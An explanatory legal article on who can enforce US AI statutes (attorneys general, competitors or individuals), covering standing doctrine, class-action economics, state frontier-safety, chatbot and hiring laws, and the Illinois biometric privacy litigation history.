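# Who enforces AI rules: competitors, attorneys general or individuals

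## Who can enforce a law, and when is a case worth bringing?

Enforcing a law means taking action, usually in court, against those who break it. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have begun to place duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI), such as publishing a safety plan or telling people when they are talking to a machine. A company that ignores such a duty faces no legal consequence until someone with the power to enforce it brings a case. In the United States, that may be an individual who claims to have been harmed, a rival company that has lost business, a federal agency, or a state attorney general (AG). An AG is the state's chief legal officer, is elected by voters in most states, and can sue companies in the state's name. These enforcers sue for different reasons, so a legislature's choice of enforcer influences which breaches reach a court.

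Other people can only report violations. A watchdog group that catches a company breaking an AI law can publish its findings and file a complaint with an attorney general, but unless the group has a claim of its own, the attorney general decides whether to act. Most whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing) are in the same position. The law may let them sue an employer that fires them for speaking up, but that suit would be about the firing rather than the violation they reported.

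### A duty and the power to sue over it

Legislators can create a legal duty without specifying who can sue to enforce it. They can let private people or companies sue by including a provision called a private right of action, or they can give one public body, usually the attorney general, exclusive power to enforce the law. If they create a duty without mentioning private suits, it can be unclear whether private parties can sue.

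That silence was decisive in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd.* (2026). The Investment Company Act requires every share to carry equal voting rights, and Saba, an investment firm, had sued several funds for limiting the votes of large shareholders. Saba won in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that Congress decides who may enforce a federal statute and usually does so expressly. Where it has not, judges look for wording that confers a right on a particular class of people, and wording aimed at the regulated company is not enough. Congress had also given a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the power to investigate and to seek court orders and penalties, which counted against Saba. Saba Capital pointed out in a press statement that the Court had found only that shareholders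 could not sue under that provision, not that the funds had obeyed the law.

On this reasoning, if a federal AI statute only required developers to test their models and authorized an agency to fine them, users probably could not sue under it, though they might still have a claim under some other law, such as negligence. State courts interpret state statutes by their own rules, so a state legislature that wants certainty has to say in the statute whether individuals can sue.

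### What the winner gets and who pays the lawyers

A private plaintiff who wins ordinarily recovers what she lost. Some statutes instead allow statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation or per person that she can win without proving a loss. An AG more often asks for a civil penalty, a court-ordered payment from the company to the state. The victims get none of it, but an AG can often seek refunds for them too. Either kind of plaintiff may also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction can cost a company more than the damages if its product depends on the unlawful practice.

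Some laws include a cure period, a set time in which a company can fix a violation before anyone may sue over it. If the company fixes the violation in time, it pays nothing, and whoever spent money uncovering the violation cannot sue.

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Two arrangements make it easier for plaintiffs to sue. Under a fee-shifting provision, a losing defendant also pays the plaintiff's lawyers. Under a contingency fee, the plaintiff's lawyer charges nothing up front and takes a share of the winnings, commonly between a quarter and a third. Contingency fees finance most class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same claim. A judge must first approve the class. In Illinois, for instance, the members must be too numerous to join the suit individually, the questions they share must outweigh those that differ from person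 to person, and their representatives must protect everyone's interests.

### Standing: whose injury counts

Even if Congress has expressly allowed a person to sue, they may be unable to do so in federal court. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court has interpreted as requiring standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court considered how real that injury has to be.

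TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an extra service that checked their customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people, including Sergio Ramirez. In 2011 a Nissan salesman refused to sell Ramirez a car because his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her own name. Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep credit reports accurate. The Act makes a company that wilfully breaks it liable for statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per consumer, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees. His class had 8,185 members, all with the same alert in their files. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive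 damages, a total of over $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that 6,332 of the 8,185 class members had no right to damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent the reports of the other 1,853 to third parties during the seven months that the class covered. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found their injury close enough to defamation, a harm that courts have always recognised. Defamation requires that a third person receive the statement, and the alerts for the 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files. These plaintiffs argued that TransUnion might have sent out the alerts at any time. Kavanaugh answered that a substantial and imminent risk can justify an injunction to prevent the harm, but that nobody can collect damages for a risk that never came about, unless exposure to it caused some separate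 harm. At the appeals court's rate of roughly $4,900 per person, cutting the class to 1,853 people reduces the award from $40 million to about $9 million.

Kavanaugh illustrated the rule with two imaginary lawsuits against a factory in Maine that broke a federal pollution law. A neighbour whose land the factory polluted may sue, but a resident of Hawaii may not, even if Congress has authorised her to sue for a fixed sum in damages, because she has lost nothing and only wants the company to comply. He also argued that choosing which lawbreakers to pursue belongs to the executive branch, whereas private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people".

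The dissenters thought Congress had already settled the matter. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that courts had for centuries heard suits over violations of private rights without requiring proof of loss. He added that TransUnion had sent out false alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. Their objection is especially strong for laws meant to prevent harm, as many AI laws are. An AI provider that skips a mandatory safety test exposes its users to risk, but after *TransUnion* that risk alone will not support a claim for damages in federal court.

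Thomas also noted an old exception. The first Congress passed six statutes that let private informers sue over conduct harmful to the general public and share the proceeds with the government. Some whistleblowers can still bring suits of this type today, mainly over fraud against the government.

Article III does not bind state courts, and many of them define injury more broadly than federal courts do, as Alicia Bannon explains in State Court Report's *A Primer on Standing in State Courts* (2024). In *A Survey of Constitutional Standing in State Courts*, Sassman (2015) concluded that federal doctrine has had an "outsized, but not controlling" influence on the states. Texas is among the states that follow it more closely, though a *Texas Law Review* note, *Standing in Texas*, found that the state had yet to decide whether to adopt the newer federal view of concrete injury. Thomas predicted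 that TransUnion's victory might prove hollow because state courts, which Article III does not limit, could become the only forum for such class actions. Plaintiffs have tried suing there. According to *Litigation Whack-a-Mole* (2024), an account of the practice by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, some even disclaim any concrete injury so that the defendant cannot move the case to federal court.

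State courts can also dismiss a case for lack of standing. In *Fausett v. Walgreen Co.* (2025), a customer sued because the pharmacy chain had printed the first six digits of a payment card on her receipt, which she had kept at home. The Illinois Supreme Court repeated that Illinois does not follow federal standing law, but found that she lacked standing under Illinois law because an increased risk of identity theft is not a concrete injury. The statute's wording mattered, because Congress had made the violator "liable to" the consumer without specifying who may sue, and the court therefore applied its ordinary requirement of a concrete injury. Illinois's biometric privacy law (BIPA), by contrast, lets "any person aggrieved" sue, and in 2019 the same court allowed suits under it without proof of harm beyond the violation itself. *Fausett* left open whether plaintiffs under a statute worded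 like BIPA might also have to show a concrete injury.

### When a private suit pays

A plaintiff who cares only about money should sue if the chance of winning, multiplied by the recovery, exceeds the cost of the case. This rule assumes that the plaintiff values a certain $1 million and a 50% chance of $2 million equally. Few individuals do, but *Risk Preference Asymmetries*, a *Harvard Law Review* note, argues that companies and plaintiffs' lawyers tend to act as if they did, and they make most of the decisions in class actions.

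Suppose a company's AI billing system overcharges a million customers by $40 each, in breach of a statute, and the chance of proving it is 30 percent. One customer suing alone can expect 30 percent of $40, which is $12. If her lawyer's time costs $10,000, she will not sue. Even in a small claims court, where she needs no lawyer, the filing fee and a day off work would cancel out the gain. Fee-shifting, which makes the company pay her lawyer if she wins, barely helps. A win would bring her $10,040, but she would spend $10,000 whether she won or lost, so she would need a better than 99.6 percent chance of winning to make the suit worthwhile. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, observed that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Klerman quotes the line in the *University of Chicago Law Review* and sets out the economic argument behind it, which is that without class actions nobody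 would sue over small, widespread harms, and nothing would deter companies from causing them.

If one lawyer sues for all million customers, $40 million is at stake, and the claim's expected value is $12 million. Suppose the case costs $2 million to run and the lawyer advances that sum for a 25 percent contingency fee. Her expected fee is $3 million, more than her costs, so she takes the case. The customers as a group would gain from any suit with a better than 5 percent chance of winning, but the lawyer needs better than 20 percent, so suits with odds in between will go unfiled. Real cases can be larger. Feldman, in a brief of *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc.* (2004), describes a class action for 17 million borrowers who each sought $15 to $30, which puts between $255 million and $510 million at stake.

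All this depends on a judge approving the class. In *Pastor v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (2007), a federal appeals court refused to let tens of thousands of people with small claims against an insurer sue as a class. According to FindLaw's summary, each claim would have needed its own hearing, and the hearings together would have cost more than the claims were worth. A uniform overcharge avoids that problem, but claims that a chatbot gave every user different bad advice might run into it.

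Finally, the law might also set statutory damages of $1,000 per person. The customers' combined loss is still $40 million, but the company would now owe $1 billion if it lost. At the same 25 percent, the lawyer's share would be $250 million (judges often allow less in cases this large), and a suit that costs $2 million would be worth bringing at any chance of winning above 0.8 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of losing would give the company an expected loss of $10 million, so it may well pay several million to settle a claim that it would almost certainly have defeated. Statutory damages help a customer who sues alone much less, since even with fee-shifting she would need a 91 percent chance of winning.

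A lawsuit over severe harm to one person doesn't need any of these mechanisms. Damages for a death or disabling injury can reach millions of dollars, enough for a lawyer to take a single case on contingency.

### How the calculation changes for an attorney general and for a competitor

An AG has salaried lawyers and a fixed budget, so bringing one case means giving up another. An office with ten consumer lawyers that assigns four of them to the billing case for two years gives up much of the other work it might have done. The AG does not personally keep civil penalties, and money is only one of the benefits to consider. A million overcharged residents are also voters, and a refund for each of them makes a good announcement. The AG does not need a judge to approve a class, and *TransUnion*, which concerned private plaintiffs, does not stop a state from enforcing its own statute in its own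 courts before anyone has suffered harm. An AG can therefore bring a case that would never recover its cost. An AG is equally free to pass over a case that the office would win, perhaps because the company is a large local employer or because no voter has heard of the breach.

A competitor that loses sales has suffered a monetary harm, so it has little trouble establishing standing. Suppose the overcharging company advertised low prices, made up the difference through its billing system, and took $5 million in profit from an honest rival. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the rival can expect $1.5 million in damages, too little to justify a $2 million lawsuit. If winning would also bring an injunction that restores $10 million in future business, the expected gain rises by $3 million to $4.5 million, and the suit is worth bringing. The customers receive none of that money and benefit only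 if the overcharging stops.

A competitor may also profit from suing whatever the verdict, because legal bills, a delayed product launch and months of bad publicity all weaken the defendant. If that is worth more than $2 million to the plaintiff, suing makes commercial sense even with no chance of winning. But a company that follows the same unlawful practice as its rival will seldom sue over it, because the rival could countersue with the same claim.

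## Whom do the US AI statutes allow to sue?

State legislatures have written most of the AI-specific duties that companies face in the United States, and they usually let only the attorney general (AG) enforce them. California, New York and Illinois all chose the AG for their frontier safety laws, which cover the companies that train the most capable general models. Colorado and Texas did the same for automated decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, but Illinois put its rule for employers into a civil rights law that already let individuals sue. For companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner and have many young users, California lets injured people sue, but New York does not.

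| Law | Main duty | Who may sue | Remedy | Cure period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | AG; employees over retaliation | Up to $1 million per violation; for employees, an injunction and lawyers' fees | None | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with a shorter reporting deadline | AG | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | None | January 1, 2027 |
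| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | AG | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | None | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tell people when software influences an important decision; explain refusals | AG | Up to $20,000 per violation | 60 days, until 2030 | January 1, 2027 |
| Texas TRAIGA | Do not build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime | AG | $10,000 to $12,000 per curable violation; $80,000 to $200,000 per incurable one | 60 days | January 1, 2026 |
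| California SB 243 | Disclose that a companion chatbot is not human; protect minors and suicidal users | Anyone a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; injunction; lawyers' fees | None | January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Do not use AI that discriminates against workers; tell them about its use | The worker, after filing a charge with a state agency | Actual damages, back pay, lawyers' fees | None | January 1, 2026 |
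| California AB 2013 | Publish a summary of training data | Not stated | Not stated | None | January 1, 2026 |

### Frontier safety laws

SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no materially false statements about those risks. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

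SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish basic facts about each new model. But its penalty clause names only large developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller one that hides an incident. The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois are also limited to large developers.

New York originally set much higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lowers the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and provides that nothing in the act creates a private right of action. It also lets an office in the Department of Financial Services, on its own authority, fine a large developer $1,000 for each day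 the developer operates without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts.

Illinois copied New York's penalty amounts and added a penalty for skipping the yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the penalties go into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. If the office can spend that money, it has a stronger financial reason to sue than an attorney general's office whose penalties go into the state's general budget.

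Employees are the only private parties who can sue under SB 53, and only over retaliation. The act protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court for an injunction, and if she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An injunction stays in force while the company appeals.

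California's new section gives whistleblowers injunctions and lawyers' fees. It also preserves remedies under other California laws, and the state's general whistleblower law allows damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and lawyers' fees, which is true only of the new section taken alone. Legislators removed contractors from the section shortly before the final vote, so an outside tester who finds a breach cannot use it. The Illinois act bans retaliation in similar words but has no clause on employees' suits, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

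### Automated decisions

Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that uses software to help decide on a job application, a loan or a lease must tell the applicant. An applicant who is refused can ask the company to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. The company cannot lawfully ignore the request, but if it does, the applicant cannot sue under the act, and only the attorney general can compel an answer. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study mainly of how states govern their own AI systems, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues distinguish a duty that an institution owes from a right that the affected person can invoke. They found that North Carolina's agencies had a duty to notify people about AI, but that nobody outside government could enforce it. Colorado's applicants are better off because they can at least make a request.

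The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). This is lower than the frontier laws' $1 million, but Colorado's consumer protection act counts a separate violation for each affected consumer, so an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe up to $20 million.

Before suing, the AG must give the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. A company could therefore neglect its notices until the AG's letter arrives. The cure period doesn't protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, which makes waiting riskier, but the AG has to show that the violations were knowing or repeated. Colorado's 2024 act, which legislators repealed before it took effect, also gave only the AG power to enforce it. It offered companies an affirmative defense instead of a cure period (Byte Back, 2026). To use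 that defense, a company would have had to discover and fix the violation through its own testing, review or user feedback, so it would have had more reason to look for problems before the state did.

Legislators assumed that the new act would require 0.4 of an additional staff post and appropriated $46,190 for it. They also told the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, how many suits the office has filed and how many cure periods it has offered. The reporting duty and the cure period both expire on January 1, 2030, so the legislature will receive two reports unless it extends the reporting duty.

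Colorado still lets individuals sue over discrimination itself. An applicant who believes biased software led to her rejection can sue under the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, and the court divides fault between the software's developer and the employer that used it. The new act also voids contract terms that would make either of them pay for the other's discrimination. These suits depend partly on the notice requirements, which only the attorney general can enforce, because an applicant who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to suspect it was biased.

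The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) covers more than automated decisions but demands less of companies. It forbids discrimination only if the developer or user intended it, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must give companies 60 days to fix a violation. A Texan who thinks a company has broken the act can file a complaint on the attorney general's website but cannot sue under the act.

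In 2024 Illinois instead amended an existing civil rights statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. They must also tell workers that they use AI for these purposes. The Act's usual procedure applies, so a worker files a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights, normally within two years, and can later take the case to court. Workers already had a private right of action for discrimination, so the legislature did not have to create one for AI.

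A second Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *SB0317* on disclosing AI to consumers, also treats a violation as an unlawful practice under the state's consumer fraud act. The AG and local prosecutors can therefore enforce the bill, and anyone who suffers actual damage can sue.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

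Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual damages, whichever is greater, and the operator pays her lawyers if she wins. Suppose a chatbot fails to send a teenager 30 required reminders, and this contributes to a sleep disorder that costs $4,000 to treat. She could recover $30,000 if a court counts each missed reminder as a violation, but would get $4,000 if it counts the whole failure as one. A teenager who didn't get the same reminders but wasn't harmed would probably recover nothing, because "injury in fact" comes from the law of standing and excludes people who can show only that the company broke a rule.

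New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. It has no private right of action, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day. Families in New York can still sue a chatbot company for negligence or over a defective product, but they cannot claim a fixed sum for a breach of the companion law.

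### The indirect route through California's Unfair Competition Law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Legislators named no enforcer and set no penalty. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because the UCL covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue under it over a breach of almost any other law, even one that gives her no right to sue.

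California's attorney general, district attorneys and the city attorneys of large cities can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without showing that anyone lost anything. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property as a result of the violation. They can win an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages.

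The wording of SB 53 suggests that its AG-only clause does not block UCL suits. The clause reserves "a civil penalty described in this section" for the AG and does not mention injunctions or restitution. Another provision states that the act does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law, which includes the UCL. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another statute blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court let customers use the UCL to sue over breaches of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action.

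California's consumer privacy act bars people from using a violation of it as the basis for a private suit under any other law. SB 53 has no such provision, though California's legislators knew how to write one. Texas included a similar provision in TRAIGA, and Colorado's consumer protection act does not apply where it conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive authority.

The better reading is that SB 53 does not bar private suits under California's Unfair Competition Law, but that most private plaintiffs would fail because they could not show a loss. A developer would object that such suits defeat the purpose of naming a single enforcer. It could cite the insurance cases, in which California courts have refused to let plaintiffs revive a forbidden private claim by relabeling it as unfair competition. That argument has some force, but in those cases the state's highest court had already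 ruled out private suits under the insurance statute.

A user who pays $20 a month for a chatbot loses no money if the developer never publishes its safety framework, because she still gets the chatbot she paid for. She has a stronger case if she subscribed because of a false statement the developer published about its safety testing. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A class of subscribers could make the same argument about a false safety claim, but they would have to show that the claim influenced their decision to buy.

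AB 2013 presents a similar difficulty, because an author whose books a developer copied may have lost money through the copying, but probably not through the missing summary of training data. Many breaches would also go unnoticed. Shen, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that outsiders can rarely check such a summary by questioning the finished model, since a model may have learned from a text without reproducing it. They suggest that consumers, data workers or vendors who know a disclosure is wrong may have to prompt its verification. A vendor who has lost payments might meet the UCL's test, but a data worker who has lost nothing can only report what she knows.

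A competitor may have a better case than a consumer. Suppose a developer's published framework promises a month of outside testing before each release. The developer skips the testing, launches before a rival and wins a $10 million contract that the rival would otherwise have won. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the early launch was unlawful, and it cost the rival money. A California appeals court accepted a comparable theory in *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013), where a lawyer claimed that a company practicing law without a license had taken his business and forced him to cut his prices.

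The rival still could not recover the $10 million. In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff use the UCL to claim profits from a contract it had hoped to benefit from, because the money had never belonged to the plaintiff. The rival could seek only an injunction. That may be enough, since in the billing example the injunction alone was worth more to the rival than the lawsuit would cost. An order to finish testing the model before selling it any further would help both safety and the rival's sales.

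### Why legislators chose the attorney general

The frontier laws never came close to allowing private suits for violations. SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, would also have relied on the AG, but with far stronger remedies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the AG could have sought injunctions, damages and, for a model that caused serious harm, a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 but wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". To address opponents' concerns, SB 53's sponsors cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits while the bill was moving through the legislature.

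In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that a company might pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to cure violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. California, New York and Illinois adopted no cure period, while Colorado and Texas each adopted one of 60 days.

Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to say that it creates no way for private citizens to sue, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. Other amendments addressed concerns from Republican senators, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, but the newspaper did not attribute the amendment on private suits to any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. A private right of action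 might have reduced that support, but legislators did not vote on a version that included one.

The general case against private suits comes mostly from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that they reward lawyers more than victims, push companies to settle weak claims, and lead to conflicting rulings from different judges. A single public enforcer can give guidance, overlook harmless mistakes and apply one interpretation throughout the state. Consumer advocates answer that a right is worth little if its holder must persuade a busy official to act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long argued that privacy laws need private suits because public agencies lack the resources to pursue most violations and may come under political pressure not to. Colorado has 0.4 of a staff post for a law that covers employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, which supports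 the point about resources.

The case for letting only the attorney general sue is strongest for frontier safety. Few private plaintiffs could show a loss from a missing risk assessment, and much of the evidence is secret. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, partly because the reports might help an attacker, and a private lawsuit could make some of the same material public. But enforcement then depends on one office, which may not have the technical staff to recognize a false safety claim.

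Those reasons apply less to chatbots and hiring software, where the injured person can usually be identified and often has some of the evidence, such as a record of her conversations or a rejection letter. The fear of lawsuits over paperwork is also weaker where the plaintiff has to prove an injury, as under SB 243, than where a statute awards a fixed sum for every violation, whether or not anyone was harmed.

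## What happened when individuals could sue over biometric data?

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lets people sue for a fixed sum without proving harm. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. The act gives the attorney general no role, so enforcement depends on private lawsuits. Hardly anyone sued for the first several years. Filings rose into the hundreds after the Illinois Supreme Court made suing easier in 2019, and fell sharply after legislators limited the damages in 2024.

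### Duties and damages

Legislators acted after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt and might have sold its customers' data to raise money. People can change a leaked password but not their fingerprints.

Before a private company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get their written consent. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. The company must delete the data once the purpose for collecting it is met or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data at all, and it usually needs consent to share it.

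An employer may make consent a condition of the job, so a worker who objects to a fingerprint clock can lose her job for refusing to sign. The act mainly gives her information and a deadline for deletion.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for actual damages if they are greater. The court can also order the company to pay the plaintiff's legal fees and change its practices. Companies get no grace period to fix a violation before they can be sued. The act exempts government agencies, their contractors, and financial institutions that federal privacy law already covers, and companies have stretched these exemptions. In a case described in Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 year in review biometric privacy litigation* (2025), a federal judge treated the software company Nuance as a financial institution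 because it verified callers' voices for a financial adviser. The plaintiffs appealed.

### How the suits multiplied

Plaintiffs filed about two suits a year through 2016, according to *VIDEO – DMCAR Trend #4* (Maatman and Riley), a review of class actions by the defense law firm Duane Morris. The first prominent suits came in 2015, when Facebook faced four class actions and the photo company Shutterfly faced one (Harger, *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, 2023).

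The turning point was *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, decided in January 2019. Stacy Rosenbach sued because the amusement park had scanned her 14-year-old son's fingerprints for a season pass without obtaining consent. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no actual harm and so was not "aggrieved". The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and held that a violation of his rights under the act was enough. After that, plaintiffs could sue a company for scanning people without the required paperwork, even if no data had leaked.

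Filings in federal court rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, according to *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025). Totals that include state courts vary widely because no database covers those courts completely. For 2019, Harger counted 134 suits and Duane Morris counted 321. Both found a steep rise after *Rosenbach*.

The first BIPA case to reach a jury, in October 2022, involved truck drivers who had to scan their fingerprints to enter BNSF Railway's yards. The jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, and awarded $5,000 for each, totaling $228 million.

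In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan creates a separate claim. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager at White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint whenever she used the company's computers or looked at her pay stubs. White Castle argued that she had sued too late, because her claim arose with the first scan after the act took effect in 2008. The ruling let her lawsuit proceed but also multiplied what the company might owe. White Castle estimated that damages for its 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion. The court noted that judges have discretion over damages and that nothing in the act suggests legislators meant to destroy a business. It then asked the legislature to clarify the matter.

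### What one employer could owe

Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers who scan a fingerprint at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year, and the owner never obtained their written consent. Plaintiffs have five years to sue under BIPA. Over five years, each worker makes 2,500 scans, for a total of 250,000.

| Rule | Negligent violation | Reckless or intentional violation |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or $5,000 per scan | $250 million | $1.25 billion |
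| $1,000 or $5,000 per person | $100,000 | $500,000 |

A warehouse of that size could never pay $250 million, so the per-scan figure mattered mostly as a threat. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, slightly less than $1,000 per worker. The judge in the BNSF case set aside the $228 million award because damages under the act are discretionary, and the railroad then settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver. A court could have awarded either settlement amount under a per-person rule.

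The per-person rule makes a bigger difference to the lawyer deciding whether to take the warehouse case. Plaintiffs' lawyers in these suits typically ask for about a third of the money, which would be $33,000 if the owner was merely negligent. If the case cost $2 million to run, like the earlier billing case, even a lawyer certain to win would need 6,000 workers to break even, or 1,200 if the owner had been reckless. Many BIPA cases settle early and cost far less, but small employers are still much less attractive targets than they were.

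### The 2024 amendment and the pending cases

Legislators passed the per-person rule in the spring of 2024, and it took effect when the governor signed it on August 2. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and that person can recover at most once. A separate clause sets a similar limit for disclosure, so a company that both collects and shares a fingerprint might still owe the person two payments. The amendment also made compliance easier by allowing people to consent with an electronic signature.

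The amendment did not specify whether the new rule applied to lawsuits that people had already filed. Most federal trial judges who considered the question decided that it did not, including one who had first ruled the other way. In April 2026 a federal appeals court reversed them. Chief Judge Brennan explained in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) that under Illinois law, an amendment applies to pending cases if it changes only remedies, but not if it changes people's rights and duties. The legislature had rewritten the section on damages without changing the duties.

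Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which at $5,000 per scan would have come to $7.5 million. Under *Clay*, he can recover at most $5,000 for all the scans. The plaintiffs objected that the amendment removed companies' financial reason to stop breaking the law. Brennan answered that every change in remedies affects behavior, and that because judges could always award less, nobody had been entitled to a payment for each scan.

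*Clay* binds only the federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Several Illinois state courts had held that the amendment does not apply to older cases, according to Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*. The decision may also send some cases back to state court. Companies usually rely on a federal statute that lets them move a class action to federal court if more than $5 million is at stake, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question*. At $5,000 per person, a class now needs more than 1,000 members to pass that threshold. A company with fewer workers could therefore end up in a state court that still allows damages for each old scan.

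Large cases have continued. In October 2026, Union Pacific's argument that it was a government contractor failed to end a suit by potentially thousands of truckers, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*. Melissa Siebert, a defense lawyer quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026), expects *Clay* to help the two sides settle cases they could not settle before.

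### Who sued whom, and who got the money

Fensom and colleagues at Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, had reviewers read the records of 909 BIPA cases filed in federal court between January 2015 and September 2024. Workers brought 58 percent of the cases. Of those, 83 percent involved fingerprints, typically for clocking in and out, while 84 percent of the consumers' cases involved face scans, for instance in apps that let shoppers try on glasses or makeup.

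Defendants came from most parts of the economy. Manufacturers and retailers accounted for 44 percent of the cases, and many of the manufacturers made the biometric equipment itself. Kronos, which sells time clocks, paid $15.3 million to workers whose employers had installed its clocks. Fensom and colleagues suggest that workers have less freedom to refuse a scan and so sue more often than consumers, who can usually decline to use a feature.

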